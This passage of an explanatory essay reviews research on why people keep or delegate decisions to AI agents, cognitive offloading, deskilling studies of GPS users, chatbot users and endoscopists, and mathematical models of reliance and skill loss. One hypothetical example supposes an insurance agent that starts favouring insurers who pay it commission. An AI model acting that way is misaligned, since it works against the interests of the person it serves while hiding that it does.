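Experimental evidence suggests that people value deciding for themselves, which is *v* in the formula. In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants played a game in which the person in charge could keep the right to decide or delegate it. People often kept it even when they would have earned more by delegating. Those in control also put in more effort than was worthwhile, and many subordinates put in less than their own pay justified.

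Participants might have kept control for other reasons, such as a dislike of risk. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) therefore separated the right to decide from the money it brings. Participants chose whether to keep a decision or delegate it, and later priced lotteries with the same odds and payoffs but no decision to make. Most valued the right to decide for its own sake.

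In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured how much people prefer to keep control. Participants could bet on themselves answering a quiz question correctly or on a partner answering a different one. Based on their own estimates of the odds, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

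Overconfidence can't explain that gap, because the comparison already uses the participants' own estimates, but it does make people more attached to their own decisions. In a 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, participants chose control 20% more often than people with accurate beliefs who wanted only to earn the most. A taste for control was the only possible explanation for just 34% of that excess. Some people may therefore keep a decision because they overrate their own judgement, and they might delegate it after seeing how an agent's choices compare with theirs.

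A premium of this size would slow delegation rather than stop it. In the earlier insurance example, an agent's proposal was worth $80 to the homeowner on average. If she would give up 15% of that to stay in control, control is worth $12 to her, which is less than the $30 value of the hour she would spend choosing the policy herself. Betting on yourself in a quiz doesn't take that extra time. The comparison is rough, and someone who cares far more than average about one kind of decision could reasonably keep making it themselves.

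The participants in these experiments were also giving up control to other people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Neri and Rommeswinkel suggesting that people dislike having others affect their payoffs. If people mind interference specifically by another person, they may mind an AI agent less.

### Aversion to algorithms that make mistakes

People can also be reluctant to delegate because they judge software more harshly than they judge people. In experiments in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model err were less willing to rely on it, even though it outperformed the humans. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. After seeing an error, people overestimate *d* in the formula and so turn down handovers that would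 have helped them.

Later studies found that the reaction depends on the task. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a human, and other research in which people relied on algorithms less for tasks they saw as subjective. Patients resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook what was unusual about them. A 2025 study of 844 tasks in 104 occupations found that employees most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

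*Don't patronize me!* describes another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, which weakens the idea that aversion will hold delegation back. People who otherwise rejected a far better algorithm were willing to use it if they could slightly influence its result. An "approve" button may reassure people in much the same way. The homeowner might refuse to let an agent buy her insurance without asking her, yet happily let it choose a policy that she can veto. She would then have handed over the decision and, as in the earlier example, might overrule the agent only about twice in 100 renewals.

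### What 289 Americans would delegate

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 uses of agents in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen use from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

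People most wanted to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), which included scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Learning (2.26), household tasks (2.09) and personal finance (2.07) came next, followed by work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93). Mental health was much lower, at 1.51. Across all areas, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none".

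The averages hide some disagreement about letting an agent manage money. In personal finance, 17% of answers were to hand over everything, the third-highest share, and 19% were to hand over nothing, the second-highest.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they were happy for AI to take the lead, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. Those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of worry was associated with a drop of about 0.3 points, compared with a rise of 1.9 for trust. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference after adjusting for the other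 factors.

These results suggest that people will want to delegate more if agents earn more trust as they improve. But the survey can't show that trust causes the wish to delegate, because someone who already wants to get rid of a task may be inclined to trust any agent that offers to do it.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming. Yet only 8.8% of the codable written answers, which came only from people who wanted at least some AI involvement, explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the agent did. 66% asked for help, suggestions or collaboration, and 48% asked the agent to carry out the task itself, with some answers asking for both.

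The survey also asked how much of a task people would delegate, which is different from asking who should make the choice. Someone could want an agent to do "a lot" of the work of booking a holiday and still want to pick the hotel themselves. Respondents were also judging hypothetical agents, with no experience of their mistakes or of the time they might save. A person who says she would approve every appointment may stop reading the requests after a month, and someone who wants no help with her budget may change her mind when she gets busy.

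## Cognitive offloading and lost skill

The third premise of the ratchet argument is that handing over a decision makes it harder or less attractive to take back. If people could take decisions back as easily as they hand them over, new reasons to delegate would not trap them. In its simplest form, the premise is that someone who stops doing a task loses the ability to do it.

The loss of skill would begin with cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid in place of one's own memory or reasoning. A shopping list offloads memory, and an agent that compares insurance policies offloads reasoning.

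### Three effects that look alike

Suppose the homeowner has let an agent choose her insurance for five years. She doesn't know what policies cost this year because she never read the quotes. She could still compare two policies carefully if she tried, but while the agent is there she skims its proposal and taps "approve". She may also have become worse at comparing policies, and may no longer spot an exclusion hidden in the terms. This loss of ability through lack of practice is called deskilling.

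Missing information, reduced effort and lost ability all leave her less ready to choose a policy, but she would recover from each differently. She can make up for missing information by reading for an afternoon. Her effort may return as soon as she has a reason to try. A lost ability comes back only with practice, and until then she chooses worse than she used to.

Deskilling would therefore support the premise best, but it is also the hardest of the three to demonstrate. A researcher has to show that people once had the ability, that they now lack it even when they try, and that the tool caused the loss.

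### Search engines and memory

The best-known research on offloading is about information that people don't memorise. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported four experiments in *Google effects on memory*. In one, participants later recognised more of the trivia statements they believed a computer would erase than of those they believed it would save (Columbia University, *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google*). In another, participants believed that the computer would save each statement in one of five folders, and they recalled the folder names better than the statements. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who expect to have access to information later remember less of it but are better at remembering where to find it. This became known as the Google effect.

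The name is a little misleading. The Psychologist pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. In the first of the four experiments, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then identified the colour of words on a screen, which takes longer when the word draws their attention. After hard questions they were slower with words such as "Google", as if not knowing an answer had made them think of the internet. In 2018, a large replication project by Camerer and colleagues did not find this effect. Sparrow objected that the project had shown participants the same words repeatedly, changed a memory task meant to keep them busy, and used outdated computer terms.

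Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, retested the effect with a design that took account of these objections. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. The data were about five times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did.

Neither replication repeated the experiments on saving and erasing, which matter more for delegation. Later work supports those experiments, though Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found that the effect depends on people believing that the computer will save the information reliably. Similarly, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, found that offloading made people faster at copying patterns but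 left them with a weaker memory of what they had copied. In *Digital amnesia*, people remembered artworks much less well if they had taken a screenshot than if they had only looked.

Forgetting can also be useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments in which students remembered a file better if they had saved the previous one first. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters told them the first file might not save properly. People seem to use less memory for whatever they trust a machine to keep, which is often sensible, since the homeowner can look up this year's premiums if she doesn't know them.

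### Whether reliance spreads

For delegation to work as a ratchet, using help once must make people more likely to use it again, as well as making them forget. Storm, Stone and Benjamin tested the first effect with trivia questions (UC Santa Cruz, *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are*, 2016). One group answered a first set of questions from memory, and the other looked up the answers. Everyone then got a slightly easier set, with the option of using Google. Those who had searched the first time were more likely to search again, even when searching meant getting up from a sofa to use an old, slow iPod touch.

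*Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper on offloading, reviews studies that show the same tendency. People in these studies could set reminders for themselves, and they tended to use more than they needed. They used more if the experimenters had allowed reminders earlier. People with less confidence in their own performance were also more inclined to offload.

These findings make the ratchet more plausible, because someone who gets used to asking for help with hard questions may then ask for help with questions she could have answered. But the participants did the same kind of task throughout, so the experiments can't show that reliance spreads from trivia to travel plans, or from insurance to electricity. They also don't show any loss of ability, since one round of searching is unlikely to damage anyone's memory. The participants may simply have learned that searching works, since they were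 more accurate when they searched.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Chatbots can take over reasoning as well as memory. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of what happens when people lose access to a chatbot. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had every solution, so participants could just type "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The chatbot group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

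That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with a chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. The analysis therefore kept 97% of the chatbot group but only 74% of the control group, which had probably lost more of its weakest members. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without help. Among the remaining 585 people, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be due to chance.

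The third trial tested reading comprehension. Its 168 participants answered five questions with or without the chatbot and then three more alone. On the last three, the chatbot group answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. If skipped questions count as unsolved, the extra skipping accounts for a little over half of the gap in correct answers.

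The results look more like missed practice and reduced effort than lost ability, because people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems, while 61% of the chatbot group in the second trial said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Asking for hints may have protected them, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others in ways that the first test didn't detect.

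Liu and colleagues suggest that using a chatbot changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working without one feels harder than before. This would reinforce itself, because each use would make the next more tempting. But the trials tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour. The participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, and they might have tried harder if it had.

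Longer studies of students had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A tutor version that supported students as they worked partly prevented this harm. Liu and colleagues also cite Barcaui, who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

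These students were still learning, so they may have failed to gain an ability rather than lost one. The difference matters when someone wants to take a decision back from an agent. A homeowner who compared policies for 20 years before getting an agent can return to a skill she once had, but her daughter, who has had an agent since she first rented a flat, would have to learn it from the beginning.

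### Accepting wrong answers

The chatbot in Liu and colleagues' trials gave correct answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when the AI is sometimes wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made it accurate on some questions and wrong on others.

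People with access to an AI assistant consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem, in which the person still judges whether the answer makes sense. Using the assistant made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

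The 15-point drop means that some people gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. They had the ability and didn't use it, so the drop can't be a loss of skill. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback after each question, which may have weakened the pattern but did not remove it. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to surrender, and trust was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate in Wheeler and colleagues' survey.

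Surrender can still help on average. If the gains and losses stayed the same however often the assistant was wrong, access to it would improve people's accuracy as long as it was right more than three times in eight. For the same reason, the homeowner does well to approve her agent's proposals without studying them. Her good overall results would therefore not show that she can catch the agent's mistakes.

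### Years of satellite navigation

Evidence of deskilling has to come from people who have used a tool for much longer than 15 minutes. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They estimated each driver's total hours of GPS use, then tested the drivers in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. A person can solve these mazes with a mental map ("the path is a bit to the right of the pyramids") or by memorising moves ("go left when I see the pyramids").

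Drivers who had used satellite navigation more tended to rely less on mental maps, notice fewer landmarks and draw poorer maps of one maze afterwards. These links were weak, each explaining only about 4% to 7% of the differences between drivers, and six of the study's 11 measures had no reliable link with lifetime use. Heavy users needed no more attempts than other drivers to learn the mazes. They seem to have navigated differently but still been able to find their way.

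Dahmani and Bohbot nevertheless argue that satellite navigation made people's spatial memory worse. They retested 13 of the drivers about three years later, and those who had used it most in the meantime declined more on some measures, including map drawing. Dahmani and Bohbot reject the explanation that people who are bad at navigating simply use satellite navigation more, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction lower than other drivers did.

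That is weak evidence, because the ratings were a poor guide to how well people navigated. In one maze they were unrelated to performance. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then did worse on part of the test. The follow-up had only 13 people, so its estimates are also very imprecise. The correlation between using satellite navigation and a change in self-rated sense of direction could have been anywhere from −0.92 to 0.98, almost the full possible range.

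Earlier studies that Dahmani and Bohbot cite give firmer support to the more modest claim that people who follow satellite navigation along a route learn less about that route than people who use a map. Those using satellite navigation don't store the information, just as Sparrow and colleagues' participants didn't store the statements they expected to find again. It is less clear whether this weakens people's ability to navigate in general. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) noted that there was still little research on how using these devices relates to the ability to navigate without them.

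### Endoscopists before and after AI

A study of Polish doctors is the most widely discussed evidence that AI can erode an existing skill. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 endoscopists at four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on automatically only on some days, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

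The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies they did in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

A before-and-after comparison can show that the rate fell, but not what it would have been without AI. If the rate at similar clinics that never used AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI could explain only about two of the six points. Budzyń and colleagues had no such clinics for comparison, and much else changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

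Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Chance could also have contributed. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if those starting rates had been unusually high for a few months.

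Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. They also point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate. But when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without AI before it arrived. AI may have only partly made up for a decline it had caused, or something else, such as the heavier workload, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study's data aren't enough to separate these explanations, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

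The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. But a Norwegian trial published in June 2026 looked for the effect and didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

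| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Three of the experienced doctors got worse between the first and last periods, and three got better. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. Their rate was also higher afterwards, but not once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients.

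Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. That would fit a change of habit, with doctors searching less actively because they are used to the machine pointing things out. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI.

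The Norwegian result does not rule out a fall among the experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they had it, and some found its alerts annoying, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Training with AI may even improve skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, the result could easily be due to other differences between them.

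### Whether a lost skill matters if the tool stays

Even if people lose skills, they may not need them. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading* argues that everyday life requires people to remember fewer and fewer trivial facts. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel.

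The homeowner could make a similar calculation. Suppose she is out of practice and would choose a policy worth $60 less to her than the one she would once have chosen, and that her agent is unavailable one year in 20. Her lost skill then costs her an average of $3 a year, while the agent saves her an hour worth $30 every year, so it would not be worth practising just in case.

This is a good reply to the claim that deskilling is harmful, but it doesn't show that people can easily take decisions back. It actually explains why they might let themselves lose the ability to do so. It also assumes that the tool replaces the person's skill completely. An endoscopist and an AI system work together, so if the doctor searches less carefully, patients may lose some of the benefit of the AI even when it is always on. People also need some skills to learn others. A pupil with a calculator may never need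 to add fractions by hand, but Liu and colleagues argue that she needs to understand fractions before she can learn algebra.

The calculation also depends on the agent staying as good as it was. Suppose it used to choose as well as she once did, but begins to favour insurers that pay it commission. Its choices are now worth $60 less to her each year. With her old skill, she could take the decision back and be $30 a year better off, after counting the hour it takes her. Out of practice, she would choose no better than the agent and still spend the hour, leaving her $30 a year worse off until her skill returned. Practising may still be worthwhile in the long run, but she will start only if she notices that the agent has got worse. Van de Sande and colleagues accept the loss of some skills on a similar condition, that people keep the abilities they need when automation is missing, working badly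 or misleading them.

### Doing a task and judging the result

Choosing a policy and noticing that an agent has chosen badly are different skills, and someone taking a decision back normally has to notice the bad choice before making a better one. If the homeowner can still recognise a bad policy but can no longer find a good one, she knows that she needs to practise or get help from someone else. But if she never notices that the agent's policy is bad, she has no reason to look for a better one, even if she could still find it.

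Checking a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who lets an agent choose her insurance can check whether a policy covers flood damage by reading a page or two, even if she could never have found the policy herself. But this only reveals faults in what the agent shows her. To learn that it overlooked a better policy, she has to search the market, which is the task she delegated. Similarly, an endoscopist can look at a spot that the AI has marked and dismiss it as harmless, but has to find an adenoma to know that the AI missed it. Someone who loses the skill to do a task therefore also loses the ability to notice what the agent has missed.

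People can judge badly long before they lose any skill. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers to questions that some of them could have answered correctly, and came away more confident. In one experiment they even got immediate feedback, which the homeowner doesn't get. She may not learn that her policy has a gap until her basement floods, and she may never learn that she overpaid.

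A principal also has to judge her own ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. Someone who underestimates her ability may leave a decision with an agent even when she knows the agent is handling it badly. The reminder studies fit this idea, since less confident people were more inclined to offload.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance both with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. The homeowner could do something similar by choosing a policy herself before she looks at the agent's choice. This takes her an hour, but it gives her practice and lets her check the agent's choice for omissions as well as visible faults. She has some reason to keep trusting the agent if the two policies match, but if they differ, she still has to work out which of them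 made the mistake.

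## Mathematical models of reliance and skill

The studies of offloading lasted from a few minutes to a few years, so they can't show where growing reliance eventually leads. Researchers can explore this with mathematical models, but only by assuming how skill and reliance affect each other. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) analyse one such model in detail in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*.

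It describes a person who faces a steady flow of similar tasks, such as a translator with dozens of business letters a week. She translates some herself and gives the rest to an AI system. Her skill when she works alone, θ (theta), and the share of letters she delegates, *p*, change over time, while the AI's skill, θₐ, stays the same. θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance.

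### How skill and reliance change

Her skill changes at the rate

dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ].

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. She learns only from the letters she translates herself, and she learns faster the further she is from perfect. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with her current skill. Δ (delta) sets how quickly she forgets compared with how quickly she learns. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps her skill between 0 and 1 by slowing changes near either end.

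The share she delegates changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

Here (1 − θ)² measures her errors and (1 − θₐ)² measures the AI's. She delegates more when the AI makes fewer errors than she does, and less when it makes more. κ (kappa) sets how quickly she adjusts.

Huang and Vishnoi's standard example uses Δ = 2 and κ = 3. If the translator delegates 30% of her letters whatever the results, learning and forgetting balance when her skill is 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54. Her skill settles at that level, whereas without AI it would keep rising towards 1.

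Now suppose that she adjusts the share according to the results. She starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her letters to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Per unit of time,

- her skill changes by 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.043
- the delegated share changes by 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.6² − 0.5²) = 0.069.

The arrangement looks good at first, because she is getting better at translating and her clients are getting better translations. But as she delegates more, she practises less. When her skill has reached about 0.43 and the share she delegates about 40%, she starts to forget faster than she learns. Her skill falls before it has caught up with the AI's, so she delegates still more, until she delegates everything and has no skill left. If she had kept delegating only 30%, her skill would have overtaken the AI's.

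She would also have overtaken the AI if she had started with the same skill but delegated only 20% of the letters. The share she delegated would have grown to about 25% by the time her skill reached 0.5. From then on she would have done better than the AI, so she would have taken back more and more letters until she was translating all of them at full skill.

### Why the starting point matters

Nearly everyone in the model ends up in one of these two states, and which one depends on where they start. The boundary between the two groups of starting points passes through a balance point, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and learning exactly offsets forgetting. The share she delegates at that point is

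*p* = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ),

which is 0.33 for an AI skill of 0.5. For people with less skill the boundary is lower. At a skill of 0.4 it is about 24%, which is why starting at 20% and starting at 30% lead to opposite results. Beginners are therefore the most at risk, because even modest delegation can put them on the wrong side.

With a better AI, more starting points lead to a complete loss of skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the balance point falls to a share of 11%, and the translator who started at 20% loses her skill too. An improvement in the AI can also undo a recovery. Six time units after starting at 20% with the weaker AI, she would have a skill of about 0.6 and be delegating about 15% and falling. If the AI's skill then jumped to 0.8, she would start delegating more again and eventually lose all her skill.

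Early gains can also precede later losses. The translator who delegates 30% starts with an average error of 0.327, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. But if she had never used AI, she would have caught up with the AI after 0.74 time units and gone on to make almost no errors. Full delegation leaves her permanently with the AI's error of 0.25. With an AI skill of 0.8, catching up would take 5.1 time units, so the gains could last about seven times as long before the loss appeared.

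### When people take tasks back in the model

The translator takes letters back only while she does better than the AI. On one side of the boundary, people eventually take everything back. On the other side, people who start out better than the AI may take some tasks back at first, but they still delegate so much that they stop being better than the AI, and then they begin delegating more again. The model therefore supports the third premise of the ratchet argument only for some people. It also covers only one kind of task, so it can't show that someone who delegates letters will go on to delegate her insurance.

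The model includes no explicit obstacle to taking tasks back, such as a contract the translator must cancel or old dictionaries she must find. She keeps delegating because the AI does better today, and she doesn't consider that practice would make her better next year. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) adds some inertia by making the share change about 25 times more slowly at 99% than at 50%. But Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor to keep the share between 0 and 1, and have no measurements to support it.

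They also try a simple substitute for foresight, in which the translator counts a penalty against each letter she delegates. In the example, a penalty of 0.11 would make an AI with a skill of 0.5 look like one with a skill of 0.4, and the translator who starts at 30% would then recover. But the penalty is fixed, and she doesn't base it on what she expects to lose.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who adopts AI even though she anticipates losing skill. Her choice may be sensible if she cares much more about the near future than the distant future. The person who decides may also not be the one who loses the skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which builds on this model, mainly considers a manager with a three-year horizon and treats the worker's longer horizon as a variation.

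### What the long-run loss depends on

The translator does worse in the long run only because she could eventually have outperformed the AI. Suppose instead that the best human translators reach a skill of 0.7 and the AI has 0.9. Her error would be 0.09 after a lifetime of practice, but 0.01 if she delegated everything. When AI is better than the best humans, delegating therefore doesn't worsen long-run performance. She would still lose control, because she could no longer do the work without the AI or judge whether it was translating as she wanted.

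The loss also depends on how fast people forget, and the value Δ = 2 is illustrative rather than measured. If Δ were 0.1, the balance point for an AI skill of 0.5 would be at a share of 91%. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI use doesn't lower long-run productivity if skill barely decays. Some well-practised skills may decay this slowly, perhaps including those of the experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial.

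The translator also gets accurate feedback on her own work and the AI's, which few people get. Huang and Vishnoi find that more people are on the path to losing their skill when they overrate the AI, and fewer when they underrate it.

Other changes make less difference. Huang and Vishnoi vary the error formula, add random noise, split skill into two parts and let people learn from the AI's output. They still find two end states in each case, though they rely partly on simulation rather than proof. People who learn from the AI's output keep some skill even if they delegate everything.

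### Whether a whole group can go back

People also decide whether to use AI by watching others. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. The payoff from working alone equals the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and the payoff from working with AI is the same for everyone. From time to time, each person looks at someone else and tends to copy their way of working if that person's payoff is higher.

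A population of experts adopts AI once its payoff exceeds 1. If skills never faded, people would drop AI as soon as its payoff fell below 1. When skills do fade, with Lambiotte's usual settings, the population drops AI only if its payoff falls below about 0.32. The first people to drop AI have almost no skill left, so their payoffs are low, and many return to AI before they have relearned enough for others to want to copy them. Working without AI spreads only if, on average, more than one AI user copies each of them before they return to AI.

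Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while changing the speed of forgetting has no effect on it. Studies of deskilling that measure only how much skill people lose therefore miss an important factor, which is how fast they relearn. The speed of forgetting does affect how long a temporary advantage must last to make people dependent. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte doubled the benefit of using AI from 0.6 to 1.2 and later restored it, as if a period of low prices had ended. People always went back to working alone when the increase lasted 15 time units, and always stayed with AI when it lasted 17. A time unit is a week if people reconsider their use of AI once a week, but Lambiotte did not calibrate the model with data.

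Some work becomes less valuable when many people use AI for it, because the results look alike. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) find in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* that a population can get stuck using AI only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. This drop in value might lead some writers and designers to work without AI again, but it would hardly affect the homeowner, whose insurance policy is worth no less because her neighbour's agent picked the same one.

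### A claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make much bolder claims with a similar model. They write *H* for human capability, *D* for the share people delegate and *K* for the AI's capability:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, practice builds skill and disuse erodes it. The small constant ε, usually 0.01, lets people relearn even from zero skill. The main addition is social pressure, which makes each person's delegated share grow faster when the average share across everyone, *D̄*, is higher.

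This makes taking tasks back much harder. Under Park and colleagues' standard settings, the delegated share in a population of identical people falls only if *H* is greater than *K* + *D*. If the AI's capability is 0.85 and people already delegate more than 15% of their tasks, even people with perfect skill will delegate more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. When AI capability was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. Average human capability ended at 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, and at 0.16 when AI capability was 0.90. They call the steepest part of this fall, near an AI capability of 0.85, a critical threshold.

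That threshold, the level of AI at which people tip between full skill and full dependence, depends on where they start, because both states are stable in the equations whenever *K* is below 1. Everyone in the simulations started with a capability of about 0.8 and with about 10% of their tasks delegated. Park and colleagues checked the threshold with different rates of learning, forgetting and social pressure, but not with a different starting capability. They also report that the threshold is lower when AI can do a broader range of tasks, but neither equation includes that range.

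Comparing real AI systems with the threshold is just as uncertain. Park and colleagues divided each system's scores on four tests by those of human experts and averaged the results. By this measure, GPT-4 had just passed the threshold in March 2023, with a score of 0.86. Using a lower estimate of its disputed bar exam result reduces the score to 0.83, which is below the threshold.

### How hard it would be to recover

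Park and colleagues also describe the loss as nearly irreversible. They estimate that people who had lost all their capability would need about 2,000 time units to regain a capability of 0.5, even if they stopped using AI. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

By the model's own equation, getting from 0 to 0.5 without AI takes about 92 time units, not 2,000, when α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The larger figure seems to ignore that learning, though very slow at first, speeds up as skill returns. At the standard rate of forgetting, people who delegate everything take about 130 time units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, so in this model they could relearn a skill about as quickly as they lost it. They stay dependent because they have no reason to start relearning while the AI outperforms them and everyone around them uses it.

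The claimed benefit of mandatory practice is more plausible, but smaller than it sounds. With an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their final capability by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305. They had started at about 0.8, however, so they still lost more than 60% of their capability. A 40% requirement raised the final figure only to 0.528.

AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. Final capability was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can invest in its workers' skills, and it also assumes that workers get little practice at coping alone if the AI never fails.

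### Why the calibrations are weak

Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from studies in four fields. For each, they took one decline over one period and calculated

β = −ln(1 − decline)/time.

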